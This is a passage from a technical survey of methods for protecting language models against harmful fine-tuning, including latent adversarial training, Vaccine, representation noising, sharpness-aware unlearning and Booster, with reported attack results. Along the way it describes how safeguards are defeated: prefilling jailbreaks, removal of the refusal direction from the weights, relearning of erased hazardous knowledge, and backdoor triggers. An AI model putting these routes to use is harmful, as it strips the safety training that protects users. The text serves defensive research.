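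The 2024 experiments were untargeted, meaning $\delta$ maximizes the loss on the desired answer, as in Vaccine. Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer, which they chose by trying several. In Llama-2-7B-chat, it was layer 4 of 32. They tested an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model on attacks absent from training and on trojans, which are hidden triggers they had planted beforehand. LAT usually balanced robustness and ordinary performance better than perturbing the input did. In the chat model, LAT removed trojans better than input perturbation with one dataset and worse with another, and some configurations made the trojans more entrenched. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and saw no principled way to set the radius.

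An untargeted perturbation has a weakness as practice for misuse. It only has to make the safe answer less likely, and pushing the model toward gibberish does that as well as pushing it toward compliance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the perturbation a target. For each prompt they had a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$. The inner search minimizes the loss on the harmful answer,

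$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

and the outer step trains the model to give $y$ under that perturbation. They perturbed only the hidden states at the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit.

### Jailbreaks and backdoors

Targeted LAT defended well against attacks that leave the weights unchanged. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. This attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 13.5% after further refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbations. The success rate of an automated search for adversarial strings was 19.7% on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training, and 0.9% with perturbations added. Training with perturbations also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The perturbations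 were applied to the token embeddings as well as the deeper layers, so the Llama-3 comparison does not isolate the effect of the deeper ones.

In the backdoor experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to turn harmful when a prompt contained a secret keyword, and tried to remove the behavior without knowing the keyword. Preference training alone did little in most cases, but adding latent adversarial training (LAT) helped for all five keywords. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the harmlessness score from a reward model was −6.95 for the original model, −1.27 after preference training, and 2.78 after preference training with LAT.

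These successes are against jailbreaks and trigger words, which change only the input and therefore only the hidden states. The weights stay fixed, including those in $g$ that were trained to handle the shifted hidden states. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can directly undo that training.

### Relearning

The same study includes one test of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge using two methods, each with and without LAT. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the hazardous text poorly, while RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains it to map such text to a random vector in its hidden states. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two examples of the removed material, up to 20 times, and recorded its best accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

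| Model | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT. LAT helped, but relearning from two examples still restored more than half of what unlearning had removed.

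The improvement is also less clear than it looks from the averages. Under attack, RMU's cybersecurity accuracy rose by 6.6 points both without LAT (from 28.4% to 35.0%) and with it (from 24.4% to 31.0%). For gradient ascent on biology, the gain was 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it. The LAT models finished lower because they started lower, and they regained a smaller share of their lost accuracy because they had lost more. LAT seems to have deepened the unlearning without slowing relearning. The results are also noisy, with only three runs per method. The standard errors on RMU's two biology figures are 5.8 and 7.4 points, about the size of the difference between the figures.

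A later benchmark did not reproduce the benefit. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and ran six attacks on each model's weights or hidden states. The strongest attack raised the score from 26% to 57% for RMU and from 32% to 64% for RMU with LAT, compared with 70% for the original model. The LAT version was worse both before and after the attack. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The two studies share several researchers, so the second team is unlikely to have misapplied the method.

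*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) raises another concern for open-weight models. It found that after LAT, two directions in the hidden states accounted for about 75% of the variance in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, more than in models trained in other ways. An attacker can find such a direction and delete it from the hidden states, which stops the model from refusing. The LAT model resisted this attack better than the other models overall, across directions taken from all of them, but it was more vulnerable than they were to a direction computed from the model's own hidden states. Anyone who has downloaded a model can compute this direction and make the deletion permanent with a small edit to the weights. The tests covered one attack of this kind on two datasets.

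### Changing what harmful inputs look like

Representation noising and representation rerouting also work on hidden states, and papers often list them beside Vaccine. They change $f$ so that a harmful prompt no longer produces hidden states that $g$ could turn into a harmful answer, whereas Vaccine and LAT train $g$ to give a safe answer from a wider range of hidden states.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the hidden states of harmful text to look like random noise. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes this as fitting them to a standard Gaussian distribution and classes the method as unlearning. Rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains the hidden states of harmful text to point in a direction unrelated to the original one, and keeps those of ordinary text in place. RMU, which uses a random target vector, is similar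 to these two methods. Neither noising nor rerouting adds a worst-case perturbation during training, so neither objective rewards the model for tolerating one. This is also why it makes sense to combine RMU with LAT. RMU moves the hidden states, and LAT then searches for a nearby shift that recovers the lost knowledge, so that training can prevent that recovery too.

To defeat noising or rerouting, an attacker has to teach $f$ to produce informative hidden states again, which is easy. In the benchmark by Che and colleagues, the strongest attack raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29% to 65% for RepNoise and from 26% to 66% for rerouting, close to the original model's 70%. Rerouting had the best overall unlearning score before the attacks, so a good score before fine-tuning did not predict how well the method would resist it.

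### Do the shifts in training resemble those in an attack?

Huang and colleagues found that Vaccine reduced both drift and harmful output, which fits their account but does not prove it. A stronger test is to limit drift directly and see whether the model stays safe. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety Anchor* by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while constraining how far its hidden states could move from those of the aligned model. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 although drift stayed at about 35. Fine-tuning on a harmless task caused more drift than this.

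The amount of drift therefore does not determine whether a model is safe. This weakens the explanation behind Vaccine more than the method itself. Vaccine places no limit on drift during an attack, and a model that tolerated every shift up to a large enough radius would also tolerate the small harmful ones. But the training only approximates this tolerance, because each step prepares the model for one direction per prompt, computed from one gradient. The radius may also be too small, since 35 is several times the largest $\rho$ that Huang and colleagues tried, although the two numbers come from different set-ups and may not be on the same scale.

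The direction in which hidden states move during fine-tuning seems to matter more than how far they move. Researchers can often find a refusal direction, along which the hidden states for requests a model refuses differ from those for requests it answers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction drifts sharply within the first pass through the fine-tuning data. A penalty that kept the hidden states' position along the original direction steady reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of a cause than Vaccine's correlation. It also fits the result in *Safety Anchor*, since a shift along one critical direction can be small compared with all the movement that harmless learning causes.

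Fine-tuning can also do damage that no training on shifted hidden states would simulate. *RefusalGuard* (2026) notes that the hidden states of harmful prompts may leave the region that leads to a refusal, or the region itself may change. Vaccine and LAT simulate the first possibility. The second is the same problem as changed later layers, because a harmful prompt could produce the same hidden state as before and the model would now comply.

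### What happens with more fine-tuning steps

If the shifts in training only partly match those in an attack, the defense should delay the damage and then fail. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Panacea*. They prepared three versions of Llama-2-7B, using ordinary safety training, Vaccine or RepNoise, then fine-tuned each on data that was 10% harmful. The three began with different losses on harmful answers. As fine-tuning continued, the loss fell for all three and their harmful scores rose, more slowly for the two defended models than for the undefended one. *Panacea* proposes a rival method, which repairs the weights after fine-tuning, but Vaccine's lead author also co-wrote *Panacea*, so a careless or hostile run of Vaccine is unlikely to explain the result.

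How much the two defenses helped at the end of training depended heavily on the task and the test:

| Fine-tuning task or test (10% harmful data) | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K math problems | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 55.5 | 53.8 | 61.5 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 23.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Harmful requests from AdvBench | 17.7 | 49.6 | 8.5 |

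The first three rows give harmful scores on requests from BeaverTails, which also supplied the safety-training data. The last row uses a different collection of harmful requests, on which Vaccine did far worse than ordinary safety training. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples in the GSM8K run. At 20%, the scores were 67.0 for ordinary training, 55.2 for Vaccine and 54.0 for RepNoise, so Vaccine's advantage over ordinary training shrank from about 20 points to about 12.

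### Choosing layers and directions

Vaccine perturbs every layer, which appears to be a mistake. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) perturbed different numbers of layers in Llama-2-7B, counting from the first. The harmful score after an attack was 14.60 with about 20 layers perturbed and 23.75 with all 32, so perturbing the last ten or so layers made the defense worse.

Their method, T-Vaccine, chooses layers automatically. It runs a batch of harmful examples through the model and computes the norm $s_l$ of the gradient at each layer's hidden state. It then samples layers with probability

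$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k},$$

so a layer whose gradient is three times as large is three times as likely to come up on a given draw. In each step T-Vaccine perturbs and trains the sampled layers, eight by default, and freezes the rest. It recomputes the probabilities at regular intervals. With 10% harmful data in SST-2 the harmful score was 14.97, compared with 23.75 for Vaccine and 30.94 for ordinary safety training, and peak memory fell from 34 to 23 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

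T-Vaccine improved on Vaccine but was still vulnerable when much of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With 40% harmful data, its harmful score was 48.30, compared with 59.88 for Vaccine and 79.24 for ordinary training. On Qwen2-7B, all three methods scored below 3 at the default setting, so there was almost nothing to defend against. Scores are also hard to compare across papers, even for the same baseline. When Llama-2-7B was given ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned on 1,000 SST-2 examples, 10% of them harmful, its harmful score was 55.2 in the Vaccine paper and 30.94 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two papers used different safety data and training lengths.

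*Safety Anchor* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about layers. While fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Lu and colleagues tied the hidden states of a few harmful prompts to their original values at a single layer. The harmful score was 76.8 when they did this at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32, the last. When they tied the states at an earlier layer, the layers after it could still learn to produce harmful answers. The two findings are compatible because training for tolerance relies on later layers to correct a disturbance, while tying hidden states works best where no later layers can undo it.

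The newer methods that pick out a direction or a final state more precisely, *Safety Anchor*, *Anchoring Refusal Direction* and *RefusalGuard*, all add their constraint during the user's fine-tuning. A company that runs the training for its customers can apply the constraint, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

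## Training for flat minima

The standard way to perturb weights during training is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Foret and colleagues designed SAM to make image classifiers more accurate on new data. Other researchers later tried it as a defense against fine-tuning, reasoning that if a loss is low throughout a neighborhood of the trained weights, it should stay low when fine-tuning moves the weights a little.

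### From the worst weight change to a penalty

SAM replaces the loss at the weights $\theta$ with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$L^{\text{SAM}}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta).$$

For a small radius, the single-gradient approximation from min-max training, $\delta=\rho\,g/\|g\|$ with $g$ the gradient, gives

$$L^{\text{SAM}}(\theta)\approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|.$$

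Training on this loss therefore lowers both the original loss and the length of its gradient. The derivative of $\|g\|$ with respect to the weights is $Hv$, where $v=g/\|g\|$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. The training step uses $g+\rho Hv$ instead of $g$.

If $g=(3,4)$ and $\rho=0.1$ again, and the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, then $v=(0.6,0.8)$, $Hv=(6,0.8)$, and the step follows $g+\rho Hv=(3.6,4.08)$. Compared with $g$, the component along the sharply curved first weight is 20% larger, and the component along the second is 2% larger.

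This penalty discourages curvature along the gradient because the gradient of a sharply curved loss grows quickly with distance from the bottom of a valley. The penalty is therefore higher on the sides of a narrow valley than on those of a wide one. At the exact bottom, $g=0$ and the penalty vanishes however narrow the valley is, but training rarely stays there because each batch of examples has a slightly different gradient.

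### What the practical algorithm leaves out

In each step, SAM computes the gradient on a batch, moves the weights by $\delta$, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then restores the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. Each step therefore takes two backward passes instead of one.

The algorithm treats $\delta$ as a constant, although $\delta$ depends on the weights. To save computation, Foret and colleagues dropped the gradient terms that come from this dependence, and in an initial experiment the classifier did worse when they included them. The update still penalizes curvature without these terms, because the gradient at $\theta+\delta$ is already about $g+\rho Hv$ and the missing terms are of order $\rho^2$.

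A single step can also find a weight change that is much less harmful than the worst one. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared a single step with a 100-step search on image classifiers. The longer search increased the loss by up to ten times as much. Training with more steps did not make the classifiers more accurate, so there was little reason to use them. The gap is more worrying for a defense, because fine-tuning may move the weights in a direction that the single step missed.

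In practice, SAM computes a separate perturbation for each batch, which places it between the single shared perturbation in the formula and the per-prompt perturbations of activation-space training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that perturbations computed on batches of 128 images improved accuracy substantially, while random perturbations, or one computed on the whole training set, hardly helped.

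They also found that flatter minima do not always generalize better. A classifier trained with SAM on large batches reached a flatter minimum than one trained normally on small batches, but it had a higher error rate on new images (6.80% versus 6.17%). So when SAM improves a model, flatness may not be the reason.

### Flattening the forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM to make unlearning harder to reverse. They trained on

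$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big].$$

The forget loss is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on unrelated text. The perturbation raises the forget loss to simulate a relearning attack. Because the two losses compete, the gradient of the forget loss is usually not zero even at the end of training, so the penalty on its length still has an effect.

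They used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Their main unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model against the forget text as if it were the rejected answer in a comparison. They ran 125 unlearning steps with $\rho=0.01$, then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 60 examples of the forgotten material and averaged the results over five random draws of those examples.

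Their score is one minus accuracy on the biology questions, so random guessing gives 0.75. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 62.5% accuracy for the original model, which would give it a score of about 0.37. The table also covers four other ways to smooth the loss.

| Unlearning method | MMLU accuracy | Before attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, two passes | 20 samples, three passes |
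|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| With random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| With curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| With weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

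After relearning on 20 samples, the SAM model answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for plain NPO. After 60 samples, the SAM model answered 55% correctly and plain NPO 63%. SAM slowed relearning, but 60 samples still restored most of the lost knowledge.

Training on new samples weakened the defense faster than repeating the same ones. SAM scored 0.45 after one pass over 60 samples and 0.59 after three passes over 20, though both amount to 60 training examples. This is a disadvantage for open-weight models, because attackers can collect as much data as they like. The attacks in the table vary the amount of data and the number of passes, and a later comparison also varies the learning rate.

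SAM lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by two points. The larger cost came from NPO itself. A model unlearned with RMU, which maps hazardous text to a random hidden state, had an MMLU accuracy of 0.57, well above NPO's 0.44. SAM helped RMU much less, however:

| Unlearning method | 20 samples | 20 samples with SAM | Three passes | Three passes with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
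| Gradient difference | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Gradient difference raises the model's loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weak result to the fact that it changes only layers 5 to 7 of 32, while an attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training worked better than perturbing only layers 5 to 7, which supports this explanation. But the models that resisted relearning best had also lost the most general ability.

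On a second benchmark, MUSE, the models had to forget either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. After relearning, the score for reproducing passages of the books was 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 for the original model. On the news articles, SAM lowered the score only from 56.6 to 51.5, compared with 58.3 for the original model.

Fan and colleagues used the Harry Potter test to study the effect of the radius. At $\rho=0.001$ the score after relearning was 70.9, slightly worse than without SAM, and at $\rho=0.1$ it was 53.0. Before the attack, the model had completely forgotten the passages at every radius, but its score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 at $\rho=0.01$ to 23.9 at $\rho=0.1$. These results suggest that too large a radius damages the knowledge the model should keep, rather than preventing it from forgetting, as Fan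 and colleagues say.

SAM also protected against changes to the input. When Fan and colleagues searched for adversarial text to put before the questions, NPO lost much of its effect, while the versions with SAM and random smoothing lost none. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in image experiments that training against weight changes gave some robustness to altered inputs.

### Random noise, penalties and averaging

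**Random smoothing** averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, using the same kind of Gaussian noise as Chen and colleagues' safety bound. It matched SAM after one pass over 40 samples, but after three passes over 20 samples it scored 0.42 against SAM's 0.59. Noise may be a weak substitute because, in a space with seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so the noise hardly ever tests the one that fine-tuning will take.

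Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, describe the difference in terms of curvature. To second order, adding noise to the weights penalizes the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all directions. SAM instead depends on curvature along the gradient, which is the more relevant direction when an attacker fine-tunes by gradient descent.

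A **gradient penalty** explicitly adds $\rho\|g\|$ to the loss, which looks the same as SAM in the derivation above, but it did worse than SAM, with 0.43 after three passes. Dauphin and colleagues show that the two agree only to low order in $\rho$. The penalty uses the curvature at a single point, while SAM takes a step and in effect averages the curvature along it. In their tests on image classifiers, the penalty helped networks with a smooth nonlinear function (GELU) and harmed those with one that has a kink (ReLU), while SAM worked with both.

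The **curvature penalty** compares the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a short distance away along $v$:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big\|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distance and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss has no curvature along $v$, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. This method came second to SAM after three passes, with 0.52.

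**Weight averaging** needs no perturbation. Fan and colleagues averaged copies of the model saved every five steps from step 100 onward. The averaged model had the highest MMLU accuracy in the table, at 0.46, and resisted a light attack, a single pass over 20 samples, almost as well as SAM. But its resistance fell to 0.40 after 60 samples, close to that of plain NPO, so testing only a light attack can overstate a method's robustness.

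### Later unlearning studies

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) recommend nearly the opposite treatment of the forget set. They analyzed a small image network whose inputs combine a signal shared by the whole class with noise specific to each image. In training without unlearning, SAM's perturbation stops the network from responding to the noise, so the network does not memorize it. They prove that when unlearning raises the loss on the forget set, this protection fails for those images. SAM then fits their noise almost as much as training without SAM does.

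SAM kept its advantage on the retained data, so it could preserve accuracy with less weight on those data. Tang and Khanna's method, Sharp MinMax, splits the model into two parts. One learns the retained data with SAM, and the other forgets the rest while making the loss as sharp as possible. They report that this gave the best unlearning on image datasets, especially for heavily memorized examples.

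The conflict with Fan and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams had different goals. Tang and Khanna aimed to remove the influence of particular images, and their tests include membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. Removing an image's influence thoroughly does not necessarily make the image hard to teach again. Their results come from image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about relearning in language models.

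Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, apply SAM to both losses and add a rule for when to stop forgetting. Their forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget text, so here a high value means that the model has forgotten. They require it to reach a threshold $\alpha$ and control the pressure to forget with a multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu(\alpha-L_{\text{forget}})\big),$$

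where $\mu$ is a step size. While the loss is below $\alpha$ the multiplier grows, and once the loss stays above $\alpha$ the multiplier shrinks, eventually to zero. The model then trains only on the text it should retain, which avoids unnecessary damage to its abilities. Choi and colleagues caution that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to attacks that recover the knowledge.

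In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on models that describe images, aiming to stop them from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Their method, SARE, adds a SAM perturbation to EFUF, an existing unlearning method. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 140 examples of the original errors.

| Model and method | Captions with a false object, before relearning | After relearning on 140 examples |
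|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 41.8% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 43.6% | 59.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 37.3% | 45.8% |

Without unlearning, the rates were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl. On LLaVA, relearning had almost no effect on SARE but erased nearly all of EFUF's improvement. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE's rate rose by 8.5 points and EFUF's by 15.5. SARE was also more robust to LoRA fine-tuning on about 10,000 ordinary examples, although its rate on mPLUG-Owl still reached 47.2%.

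SARE increased the time per step by only 7% over EFUF. It avoids the usual doubling of computation because it trains a small set of added weights and reuses the processed images for the second pass. Fang and colleagues did not measure sharpness, because an exact measurement requires too much computation for models of this size. They treated resistance to relearning as a sign of flatness, so their experiment cannot show that flatness caused the resistance.

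A competing explanation attributes relearning to which components of the hidden states unlearning changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly change the dominant components and barely affect the minor ones. Relearning easily reverses changes to the dominant components, but changes to the minor ones are harder to reverse. If that is right, the choice of components may affect resistance to relearning as much as the flatness of the loss does.

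### Flatness during harmless fine-tuning

The methods in these studies all flatten a loss before the attack. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could instead seek a flat minimum while training on their data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adaptive SAM, which scales the perturbation to the size of the weights. This addresses the flaw described earlier, that rescaling two layers changes the measured sharpness without changing what the model does.

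They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless examples from Alpaca, with $\rho=0.05$ for adaptive SAM. They also prepared two versions of each model with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, these versions answered none of the harmful test requests, while the released models answered 6% to 7%. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning, averaged over two runs.

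| Model and extra safety training | Ordinary, 100 examples | Adaptive SAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Ordinary, 5,000 examples | Adaptive SAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
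| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that adaptive SAM limits the early loss of safety but becomes less effective as fine-tuning continues. The decline is clear for Qwen, where its average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from about 43 points at 100 examples to 13 at 5,000. For Llama, the advantage was small from the start, falling from about 13 points to 9. LoRA did better than adaptive SAM in every comparison, although it also became less effective with more data.

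Two details complicate the comparison between adaptive SAM and ordinary fine-tuning. The adaptive SAM runs took about twice as many steps over the same data, because they used batches of 10 examples instead of 20. Both methods also degraded the released Llama model so much that few companies would want to deploy the result. By 5,000 examples, its MMLU score had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, which is close to guessing, and to 35.9% with adaptive SAM.

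A company that controls the training also has the cheaper option of repairing the model afterward with a few safety examples. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with ten such examples after the 100-example runs, and say that 50 were enough for recovery after the 5,000-example runs. Neither adaptive SAM nor these repairs protect a model with open weights.

### A small ball and a long path

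Guo and colleagues also measured how sharply the models' refusals depend on the weights, using the Fisher information matrix, a measure of curvature. Additional safety training had lowered the largest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was already in a flat region before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made one weight matrix in the last layer 11.2 times as sharp with respect to refusals, compared with 1.2 times in a parallel test on science questions.

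A small ball cannot rule this out. For a displacement $\Delta$ from the aligned weights, the change in the model's refusals is

$$\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^3),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix at the starting point. The first term dominates for short displacements. For long ones the remainder can dominate, and $F$ carries no information about it.

Suppose one model's safety loss rises by $t^2$ at distance $t$, and another's by $0.1t^2+t^4$. At $t=0.01$, the second model's loss has risen about a tenth as much as the first's. At $t=2$, it has risen by 16.4, compared with 4 for the first. SAM with a radius of 0.01 would favor the second model, even though it fails sooner.

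Real fine-tuning moves well beyond such a radius. Adam, the most common type of optimizer for language models, changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. With seven billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that step has a length of about

$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84,$$

or 84 times the radius that Fan and colleagues used. An attacker can also raise the learning rate, and a flatter loss may make higher rates easier to use.

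SAM still slowed relearning in their tests, so its effect must extend beyond the ball. Repeating the perturbation at every training step may lower the slope over a wider region, but the derivation of SAM does not guarantee this. Enlarging the ball enough to cover the path seems likely to remove knowledge the model should keep. On the Harry Potter test, the model retained a third less of that knowledge with a radius of 0.1 than with a radius of 0.01, and 0.1 is only about an eighth of the length of that first step.

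## Training against simulated fine-tuning

A third kind of weight perturbation, after worst-case steps and random noise, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning. During safety training, the defender takes one or more steps on harmful data, measures their effect, and adjusts the original weights so that similar steps would do less damage. The methods differ in how many steps they simulate and whether they try to keep the harmful loss from falling or the safety loss from rising.

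### One harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) simulate a single fine-tuning step in *Booster*. They first fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples and, separately, on only SST-2 film reviews. Training on the harmful examples sharply lowered the model's loss on harmful text, even text it had not seen, and made its answers harmful. Training on the reviews slightly raised that loss and barely changed the answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that a defense should make each step on harmful data lower the harmful loss by less.

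Booster therefore minimizes

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss. The bracket is the amount by which one harmful step of length $\alpha$ lowers that loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. For a small step the bracket is about $\alpha\|g\|$. Booster thus penalizes the length of a gradient, as SAM does, but it is the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower.

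Each update needs three passes through the network. The first computes the gradient of the safety loss, the second computes $g$, and the third computes the harmful gradient again after the simulated step. With $v=g/\|g\|$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big[\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\big(\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta-\alpha v)\big)\Big].$$

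Like SAM, this method treats the direction of the simulated step as a constant. The difference between the two harmful gradients is about $\alpha Hv$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the harmful loss. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the curvature is again 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. A harmful gradient of $(3,4)$ then changes to $(2.4,3.92)$ after the simulated step. The difference is $(0.6,0.08)$, so the update mainly affects the first weight, where the curvature is higher.

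The penalty is also zero for a model that already complies with every harmful request as readily as it can, because another harmful training step would not lower its harmful loss any further. Only the safety loss rules out this solution. This may explain what Huang and colleagues call a strange phenomenon: ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. Booster models still refused harmful requests, and on Gemma-2-9B their harmful score before any fine-tuning was 0.7, compared with 1.5 after ordinary safety training. During an attack, the Booster model's harmful loss started lower than that of the ordinary model but fell more slowly, and it was higher after 2,000 steps.

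### How well Booster worked, and how easily it broke

The main tests used LoRA and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples. With 10% harmful data mixed into film reviews from SST-2, the harmful score was 8.3 with Booster and 33.7 with ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the scores were 25.5 and 61.7. Booster did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews. The harmful score was also much lower with Booster on Gemma-2-9B (11.2 instead of 64.3) and Qwen2-7B (1.6 instead of 25.5).

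Booster's advantage over ordinary training was much smaller for fine-tuning on AlpacaEval's general instructions, where Booster scored 36.7 and ordinary training 40.7. Larger attacks also did far more damage. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of SST-2 examples from 1,000 to 2,500, keeping the harmful share at 10%, Booster's score rose from 8.3 to 50.9, though ordinary training did worse still, at 75.3.

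The defense is sensitive to the length of the simulated step. The harmful score was 4.7 with $\alpha=0.01$ and 8.3 with the default of 0.1, but 72.4 with 0.5, which is worse than the 31.8 of a model trained with no simulated step. Too large a weight $\lambda$ has a similar effect, with a score of 5.2 at $\lambda=20$ and 77.2 at $\lambda=100$. Huang and colleagues suggest that an overlong step no longer resembles a harmful update and can make training unstable. They also found that the best settings differ between user tasks, which is a problem for a defense that has to be finished before anyone knows the task.

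Booster needs little harmful data for its simulation. With 50 harmful examples, the score after an attack was 5.1, about the same as with 5,000, but with 20 it was 54.0.

Booster and Vaccine, which share a lead author, can be combined. The combined method computes the safety loss with Vaccine's perturbation of the hidden states and leaves Booster's penalty unchanged. With only 500 safety examples, the average harmful score across five attack sizes was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the combination. Perturbing hidden states therefore improved slightly on the simulated step alone, but it required a fourth pass per update.

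### Deciding when to flatten

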